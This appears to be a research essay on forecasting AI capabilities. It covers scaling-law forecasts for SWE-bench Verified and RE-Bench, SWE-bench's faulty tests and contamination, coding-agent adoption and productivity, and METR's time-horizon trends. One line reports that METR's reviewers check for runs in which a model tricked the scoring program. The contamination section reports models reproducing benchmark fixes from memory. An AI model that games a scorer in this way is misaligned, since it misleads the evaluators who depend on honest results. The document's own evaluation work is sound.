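The best method was off by about eight points and the runner-up by between nine and ten. The forecast used the runner-up, which predicts from release date through Elo, because companies no longer publish training compute and many leading models lack a full set of benchmark scores, while nearly all have an Elo rating. That choice was sensible, but the backtest gives little evidence of how the method should perform over a year. Some of its test periods were only two months long, and few of the models in them were the best of their time. Elo also depends on which other models are in the pool, so a rating predicted for 2026 shows only how a model would compare with those of early 2025.

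The researchers forecast scores on three benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, with 500 real software problems, Cybench, with tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench, with problems in AI research engineering. On the first two, they ran 17 models in the same simple set-up, which had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and allowed at most 50 messages and two million tokens (word fragments) per task. These runs produced a "low-elicitation" forecast. A "high-elicitation" forecast added the best results on public leaderboards, where teams had built elaborate tools around the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple set-up and 62.2% in the best public one.

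### The forecasts for 2026 and what happened

For January 2026, the paper forecast scores of 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. The corresponding forecasts for Cybench were 55% and 66%. The forecast for RE-Bench was 0.73, where 1 is the expert baseline. The paper also gave dates for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified and expert level on RE-Bench. The table compares these forecasts with the outcomes, except for Cybench, which is covered after the table.

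| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, high elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90%, high elicitation | March 2026 | Mid-March to mid-May 2026 | Up to two months too early |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90%, low elicitation | January 2028 | By September 2026 | At least 16 months too late |
| RE-Bench in January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |
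| RE-Bench reaches 1 | December 2026 | During 2025 | At least 11 months too late |

There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 4.5 as setting the record of 80.9% on 24 November 2025. Two leading models from February 2026 came within half a point of it. The high-elicitation forecast therefore looked clearly too fast on 1 February. But AI Tech Connect's *What the May 2026 board actually says* (2026) reports that the leading companies had been trading places at about 80% two months earlier, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had since become the first model above 90%, with 93.9%. So the forecast, published 13 months earlier, that a model would reach 90% in March 2026 was nearly right. Its 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027. A smooth forecast can look bad one month and good the next because scores rise in jumps.

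The low-elicitation forecast was far too low. It predicted 54% for January 2026 and 90% for January 2028, and a logistic curve through those two points reaches only about 70% by 1 September 2026. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives scores of 96% to 97% for three models on that date. All three used mini-SWE-agent, a simple set-up that SWE-bench uses for every model in its default ranking so that differences in tools don't affect the comparison.

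Mini-SWE-agent differs from the set-up of early 2025, and small changes in tools can affect scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models scored significantly better after Epoch upgraded its tools and raised its token limits in February 2026. But the top model in September averaged 1.09 million tokens a task, well below the old limit of two million. The gap probably comes mostly from better models and partly from better simple tools.

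"Expert level" can mean several things on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2025) reports that 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and that only 24% of the attempts matched or beat the reference solutions. The comparison between agents and experts also depends on time. In the same paper, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as experts when both had two hours, slightly lower than experts when both had eight, and half as high when both had 32. An agent can therefore pass the expert mark and still do worse than an expert who has a week.

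The figure of 1.13 comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a review of a public survey about the end of 2025. The record when the survey began was 0.60, so the crossing came during 2025, though its month is uncertain. The date also depends on the scoring rule. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* counts each attempt as a success or a failure, and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 62% of the time and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, 97%. By this stricter standard the change came around the start of 2026, still most of a year before the forecast date. The paper's 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which includes the actual crossing if it came after July 2025, but such a wide interval would have been little help for planning.

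Part of the gap between the RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 and the actual score of 1.13 comes from a difference in elicitation effort. The forecast was based on results from METR, which had put little effort into elicitation, so it predicted the score for something closer to an ordinary effort. The survey question, as reproduced in Mantic's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, allowed any tools and extra computing at answer time that were realistic in use, so the actual score reflected a best effort.

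AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Cybench scores rose faster in 2025 than the survey's combined forecast. The forecasts of 55% and 66% were therefore likely also too low, though the evidence doesn't show by how much.

### Whether reasoning models explain the errors

Pimpale and colleagues warned in advance that their forecast might be too conservative. They had fitted their curves almost entirely to models that improved through more training on text, and their method did not account for reasoning models such as o1.

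This explanation fits the low-elicitation results well. In 2024, a good set of tools made a model plan, write tests, check its work and try again. Reasoning models do much of this without being told. The forecast for January 2026 put the low-elicitation score 33 points below the high-elicitation score. By September a simple set-up was scoring above 95%, so a gap that large was no longer possible.

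Reasoning models don't explain why the high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high in January, since they should have pushed scores above that forecast too. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, had already raised the SWE-bench Verified record from 55% to 71.7%, while the best known RE-Bench score rose only from 0.60 to 0.61. Yet over the following year, RE-Bench scores beat their forecast and SWE-bench Verified scores fell short. One possible reason is that the elaborate tools in the high-elicitation data already provided some of what reasoning models could later do without them, so the new models had less to add.

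Human forecasters also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. The median forecast in the survey was 88%, almost the same as the formula's. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, had predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%, according to the project's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. On RE-Bench, though, the survey's median forecast of 1.1 was almost exactly right. The forecasters had much the same information as Pimpale and colleagues, but unlike the fitted curve, their forecasts could allow for reasoning models and better elicitation.

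All the forecasts used the same line to predict Elo from release date. If the only error had been that this line was too flat, scores on every benchmark would have exceeded the forecast. Some were higher than forecast and others lower, so at least one of the curves from Elo to benchmark score must also have been wrong. Either the relation between general capability and that benchmark had changed, or a single number was never enough to describe a model's abilities.

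### Whether models really share a few capabilities

A dominant component shows that scores move together but not why. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the supposed general capability is largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns applied factor analysis to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Factor analysis is related to principal component analysis, but it allows each test some error of its own. Principal component analysis doesn't separate out that error, so the quirks of one test, such as an odd answer format, can end up inside the "capability". One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on that factor.

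Kearns then built a model in which size influences several capabilities and these in turn influence the scores. Instead of one dominant factor, this model had two large ones, with 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one with 14%. Most of this change seems to come from the model's logistic scale rather than from accounting for size, because Kearns also ran a version with the same scale but without size, and it had almost the same three factors.

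Kearns next tested prediction by hiding one task at a time, fitting each method to the weakest 80% of models and predicting the strongest 20%. The average squared error, on a log-odds scale, was 1.156 for the new model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for model size alone. The new model did better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its overall advantage was not statistically significant, and about 70% of that advantage came from one task. Both methods predicted much better than size alone, so the shared factors, whatever they are, contain useful information that size doesn't.

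In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result using answers from more than 4,000 models on the same public leaderboard. A structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark predicted unseen answers at least as well as any other structure they tried. The link between model size and the general factor was very stable across different kinds of model (a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect), while the link between size and raw scores was much less stable (0.53). They also point out that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few original models, so the data may contain much less independent evidence than thousands of unrelated models would provide. This applies to Kearns's study too.

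Both studies used open models that were well behind the frontier. Zhu looked at more recent and stronger models. The main factor behind their scores closely tracks release date, so Zhu adjusted every benchmark for date to see what remained. The factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true change could have been zero. The four benchmarks meant to represent paid work or practical tasks did not form a separate factor.

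Zhu also hid one of those four economic benchmarks at a time and tested how well its scores could be predicted. Release timing and scale explained 46% of the variation in the hidden scores. A plain average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%. With linear methods, using several factors was slightly but statistically clearly better than using one average, and this held for most non-economic benchmarks too. With decision-tree methods, which fitted the data worse, the average predicted better than the factors.

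The step from 46% to 77% matters more for early warning than the step from 77% to 81%, because it shows that other benchmarks contained a good deal of information that the date did not. However, Zhu predicted scores using other scores from the same leaderboard on the same day, with the other economic benchmarks still among the predictors. A model's scores on eleven tests help to estimate its score on the twelfth, but this doesn't show that today's eleven scores can predict when the twelfth will rise.

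### Predicting a benchmark and predicting the world

Predicting one benchmark from another is easier than predicting what AI will do in the messier world outside tests. Even with a perfect formula for predicting SWE-bench Verified scores, we would not know how useful a model is to a working programmer. None of the studies above included an outcome outside benchmarks, and Zhu says that both of the study's tests are internal to the leaderboard.

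Ajeya Cotra registered predictions for 2025 in the same survey on 13 December 2024 and scored them a year later in Planned Obsolescence. Her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high, and her forecast of AI revenue was much too low. People more often expect impressive scores and disappointing use. A better formula for predicting benchmark scores would have corrected her benchmark forecasts but not her larger error about revenue.

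Under the lead-time rule, an observational scaling law can't be leading or lagging by itself. It can add notice before a benchmark moves, such as the 13 months before SWE-bench Verified passed 90%, but that notice counts as warning of a capability shift only if the benchmark moves with or before the shift.

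## SWE-bench and the arrival of coding agents

There is more evidence on how SWE-bench scores relate to real work than for most benchmarks, because SWE-bench tasks come from real software projects and coding agents often leave a record in the code they change. The evidence covers programmers' shift to handing whole tasks to AI agents and the increase in how much they produce.

### From a bug report to a hidden test

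GitHub hosts much of the world's open-source software. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Programmers submit code changes as pull requests, which a project's maintainers review and merge if they approve. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from these issues and pull requests. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that had been merged, resolved an issue, and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

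OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, an algebra library. A user reports that the function kernS crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) and includes the error message. The model gets this report and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code. A hidden test then runs kernS on the same expression and checks that the result is 2*x/(x-1). Other hidden tests check that existing features still work. The model must pass every test to get any credit. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average human fix changed about 33.

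Some tasks were much less fair. In one, a user of the scikit-learn library complains that it ignores an option called "copy". To pass, the model's code has to issue a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model can't see. OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and dropped any task in which even one reviewer found a serious fault. That removed 68.3% of them. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, released on 13 August 2024, come from the remainder. The reviewers estimated that 196 of these 500 would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

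### How the scores rose

| Date | Best published score | Task set |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1.96% | Full |
| 5 August 2024 | 20% | Full |
| 13 August 2024 | 33.2% | Verified |
| October 2024 | 49.0% | Verified |
| December 2024 | 71.7% | Verified |
| August 2025 | 74.9% | Verified |
| November 2025 | 80.9% | Verified |
| Spring 2026 | 93.9% | Verified |
| September 2026 | 96% to 97% | Verified |

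On the full set, the frontier score passed 10% between October 2023 and August 2024. On Verified, it was already above 10% at publication, so the first-rise date is August 2024. The halfway date falls between late October 2024, when an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0%, and 20 December, when OpenAI's o3 beat a record of 55%. The public could not yet use o3. CodingFleet, a site that tracks coding models, lists 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

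Part of the first rise came from better tools. In the original experiments, a search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote its fix in one attempt. An agent can open files, run the code, read the errors and try again. OpenAI noted in August 2024 that GPT-4's score on an easier subset ranged from 2.7% with an early set-up to 28.3% with an elaborate one. The date of the first rise therefore partly reflects when people built good tools around existing models. This would only be noise on most benchmarks, but it matters for SWE-bench because programmers needed the same kind of tools before they could hand over real work.

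### When programmers began to hand over whole tasks

The first popular AI coding tools suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) dates the next step to early 2025, when several tools began to edit files and run tests themselves while the programmer watched. On 19 May 2025, GitHub introduced an agent that takes an issue, works alone on a remote computer and submits a pull request. SWE-bench tests models on almost exactly this task, and May 2025 is the earliest reasonable date for the shift.

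Routine use of coding agents came later. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, such as instruction files written for them or changes that name an agent as co-author. It estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had adopted an agent by 21 February 2026, with rapid growth since March 2025. The true share could be higher because users can switch the traces off. But a project counts as an adopter if it has even one trace, so adoption doesn't prove that the project's programmers delegated tasks to agents every day.

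*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of pull requests that the firm labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%, and it rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The firm was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on its use, so other firms probably changed later.

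The shift therefore came between May 2025 and February 2026, and late 2025 is the best single guess. It was still incomplete in February 2026, when Claude Code wrote only about 4% of the commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub (METR, 2026). Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted 136.1 million commits and pull requests by agents on public GitHub up to 28 August 2026. Amplifying's count had reached 225.8 million by 1 December, so about 40% of the total came in the last three months.

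SWE-bench's lead is 9 to 18 months measured from the first-rise date and 5 to 16 months from the halfway date. The ranges are wide mainly because the shift was gradual, but even the shortest lead is positive. SWE-bench also deserves more credit than a benchmark that happened to rise in 2024, because the product that arrived in May 2025 did the same kind of work that the benchmark tests.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

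In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites faulty tests and contamination. OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one of the faulty tasks, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

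That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If nobody could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement. Someone who didn't know about the faults could have concluded that progress in coding was slowing, rather than that scores were nearing the test's ceiling. In those same months, AI's share of the work at the firm in He and colleagues' study was climbing fastest.

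Models then scored well above that supposed ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which leaves about 30 failures, so it must have solved at least 52 of the 82 faulty tasks. Stronger models may be better at guessing what a project's maintainers would want, or they may remember the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but that was not clearly specified in the issue, and matched it to the right version of the software.

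OpenAI concluded that further gains on Verified mostly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. This is a good reason to distrust differences between models scoring above 80%, but it is too strong a claim about the whole score history, because the audit found contamination without measuring how many points it adds. Jimenez and colleagues looked for contamination in 2023 by comparing Claude 2's results on tasks from before 2023 with its results on later ones. Given the files that needed editing, it solved 4.9% of the earlier tasks and 4.2% of the later ones. The difference is small, but even a larger one would be hard to detect at such low scores.

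Neither impossible tasks nor contamination changes the lead time much. If 16% of the tasks were impossible, half of the achievable score would be about 42%. The best models passed that between mid-August and late October 2024, roughly two months before the halfway date used here. If contamination had already added ten points by that halfway date, the true halfway date would be when the published score reached 60%, which o3 had passed by 20 December.

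Replacing the benchmark has been difficult. OpenAI recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro, but its best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of these faults can inflate scores, because the tests are so thin that an incomplete fix can pass.

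### What maintainers would have merged

Even flawless tests check only whether code works. Maintainers also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features alone. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and all but 31 had passed the automatic tests.

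Human reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR treats 68% as the maximum, so a model whose fixes they accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points below the automatic scores, and about half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers rejected some fixes for style, but others broke something else or did not solve the problem.

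METR doesn't interpret this as a fixed limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a pull request after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The sample is small, and it is unclear whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

This finding would have changed how people read the scores far more than faulty tests or contamination. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, passed the automatic tests on about two-thirds of the tasks. Subtracting the average gap leaves roughly 42%, so models probably didn't reach 50% by the maintainers' standard until after September 2025, about a year later than on the official score. The first programmers were already handing tasks to agents by then, so a benchmark judged by maintainers would have been at most a few months ahead of the shift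 and perhaps behind it. Much of SWE-bench's lead came from its leniency. Its automatic score measured whether fixes worked, and models learned to write working fixes before they learned to write fixes a maintainer would accept.

### Whether programmers got more done

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. It randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The result surprised METR and other experts, partly because by METR's count the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. According to Robbes and colleagues' summary of the trial, the developers overestimated their gains from AI, accepted only 44% of what it wrote and spent 9% of their time waiting for it.

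An agent can score well on a benchmark and still slow developers down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fix takes 60 minutes by hand, and that it takes 20 minutes to brief an agent, wait for it and check the result. If half of the agent's fixes pass the tests and maintainers would accept half of those, only a quarter are usable and the rest must be done by hand. The average time is 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 65 minutes, which is slower than working without the agent. If 60% are usable, the average falls to 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 minutes. In this example, the agent saves time only if more than a third of its fixes are usable. A benchmark score can rise a long way before the agent starts to save time.

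METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original group was 18% faster with AI and the new group 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included no change. The true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the trial. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

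Developers turned down paid work because it meant giving up AI. This is good evidence that they now relied on it, but weaker evidence that it made them faster, because the developers in the first trial had also believed they were faster.

The change was larger at the firm that He and colleagues studied. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By the main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, AI accounted for an increase of about 46%. Two alternative methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

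The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The firm later reversed changes at about the same rate as before. But each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. In repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain was only 12% and could have been zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which experienced developers gained nothing from AI on established projects.

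Demirer and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to examine what happens after code is written. They compared adopters of AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The number of new apps on four large app stores had risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

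Their explanation is that each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review and planning. If the previous stage's output rises by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage and σ measures how easily more code can replace human effort. The estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. SWE-bench tests an early stage of this chain, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how much more software reaches users.

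Gains may be larger inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the estimate.

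### Ability came before productivity

The studies date the gain in programmers' own output to between August 2025, when METR's second trial began, and April 2026, by which time output at He and colleagues' firm had doubled. The table gives the leads in months.

| Capability shift | Date range | Lead from first rise | Lead from halfway date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers hand whole tasks to agents | May 2025 to February 2026 | 9 to 18 | 5 to 16 |
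| Programmers produce more code | August 2025 to April 2026 | 12 to 20 | 8 to 18 |

SWE-bench scores rose before both changes, but they were a much better guide to the use of coding agents than to faster work. A score above 50% on small, well-described bugs was a good sign that people would soon hand such bugs to an agent. But in the months after scores passed 50%, the best trial available found that AI slowed experienced developers down, and the score gave no indication of when this would reverse or how large the gain would be. There is not yet a clear shift in the software people actually use, so SWE-bench can't yet be judged as an early warning of one.

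The ability was also narrower than "software engineering" suggests. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set agents 20 projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours each, such as rewriting a large program in another language. No agent completed more than 30%, when SWE-bench Verified was already nearly saturated.

In August 2024, nine months before GitHub's agent appeared, OpenAI was already using SWE-bench as one of its tests for whether a model's ability to work autonomously posed a medium risk under its safety rules. It also warned that tools built by outside developers could raise existing models' scores. OpenAI was right about what the benchmark measured, but it did not predict when programmers would change how they worked.

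## METR's time horizon and the length of work AI can finish

Most of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take a programmer less than an hour, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether an agent could finish a day's work. METR's time horizon measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can finish. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself usually finishes such a task several times faster than the person.

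A time horizon is easier to understand than a test score, and forecasters have relied on it heavily. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph*. METR was more cautious when it introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), writing that capabilities were clearly rising fast in some sense, but that the link to real-world impact was unclear.

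### From human hours to a horizon

METR's version 1.1 task set contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier, and a program scores the result. The longest would take a person about 30 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the time each task takes a person. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, because √(1 × 4) = 2. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program.

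METR fits a curve to each model's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects how capable the model is, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are log 4, or about 1.39.

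GPT-4, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 37 seconds, according to METR's figures from early 2026. Since log₂ 4 = 2, the 50% horizon gives α = 2β. The 80% horizon is 0.617 minutes, and log₂ 0.617 = −0.70, so α + 0.70β = 1.39. Solving the two equations gives β of about 0.51 and α of about 1.03. For a one-hour task, log₂ 60 = 5.91, so the log-odds are about −2.0 and GPT-4's predicted chance of success is 12%. GPT-4 could therefore sometimes finish tasks far longer than its 50% horizon, but it was 80% reliable only on tasks less than a sixth as long as that horizon.

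The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times also come from people new to the task, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster. The tasks are tidier than most real work. METR rates them on sixteen kinds of messiness, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8.

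### How fast the horizon has grown

In March 2025 METR reported that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, rising from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 to nearly an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

METR released version 1.1 in January 2026, with more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer. The trend since 2019 stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper. The last column below extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025.

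| Period covered by the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Projected horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 124 hours |

The same chart could therefore support forecasts more than five times apart, depending on where the forecaster started the line.

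On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. Some of the extra speed under version 1.1 came from new estimates for models METR had already measured. The horizons of two GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions don't measure quite the same thing.

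Costa applied the slope test used on MMLU and MMLU-Pro to seven models that had horizons on both versions. On a log scale, the slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so the versions don't differ by a constant factor. One doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Seven models is a small sample, but the slope stayed above 1.1 whichever model Costa left out.

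METR changed the tasks again on 20 November 2026, adding much longer ones and some that depend on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, which is within the range version 1.1 gave for recent years. Progress has almost certainly been faster since 2023 than before, but the fall from seven months to 3.6 is a poor measure of how much faster, because both the tasks and the period changed.

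### Forecasts from the trend

METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, underestimated later progress. Starting from about one hour in February 2025, it gives a time horizon of 3.3 hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours.

A forecast that assumed faster growth was more accurate. According to *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, METR noted in 2025 that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months, though it had only six data points. Those rates give a time horizon of 5 to 16 hours for February 2026. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). METR's November update shows no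 sign of a slowdown in 2026.

Forecasters could also be too optimistic. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt recalled that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a measured horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. Six months after GPT-5's release, the measured horizon passed eight hours.

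Ajeya Cotra made the most precise public forecast on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Cotra estimated that the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was halfway to that median. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast as much too low. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours, if it could be measured at all.

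Cotra sensibly adjusted for faster growth, but only by a small amount. Extending the version 1.1 trend since 2023 would have given 45 hours, above Cotra's 80th percentile, and extending the trend since 2024 would have given 124 hours. The chart gave better warning than the forecast based on it, but a reader in January couldn't have been sure which period's trend to trust.

### How the test ran out of hard tasks

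The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few tasks near the top of its range that the best models could not do, so the estimate depended on a handful of results. The last column below converts each interval into months of progress, with the time horizon doubling every 131 days.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width in months of progress |
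|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 16 |

In February 2026, then, the test could not distinguish a model slightly ahead of its predecessor from one more than a year further along. The data on human times was also weakest for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Small choices in the analysis also affected the results. METR's first figure for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, which it revised on 3 March after correcting a fitting mistake.

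A comparison between two models is more reliable than their overlapping intervals suggest, because the intervals show how much an estimate might change with a completely new set of tasks, and all the models did much the same tasks. Cotra relied on simpler evidence. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the test that were longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably. Outside the test, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

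On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart did not change again until the November update, so for six months the public lacked its main measure of whether progress was speeding up.

Longer tasks are expensive to build, and they may also measure something different. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Cotra points out that most month-long software projects can also be split up, at least partly. If so, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could perhaps manage much larger projects by dividing them among themselves, and a 500-hour horizon would add little. Cotra suspects this won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months.

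### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in METR's formula, where t is the human time, with a flexible curve fitted to the results, and used the same curve for all the models.

Task difficulty rose almost steadily with the time humans needed over most of the range, but it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon went from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon went from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The new curve predicted unseen results better than METR's, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Several of those models' horizons changed substantially under the new curve,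 some to values outside METR's confidence intervals.

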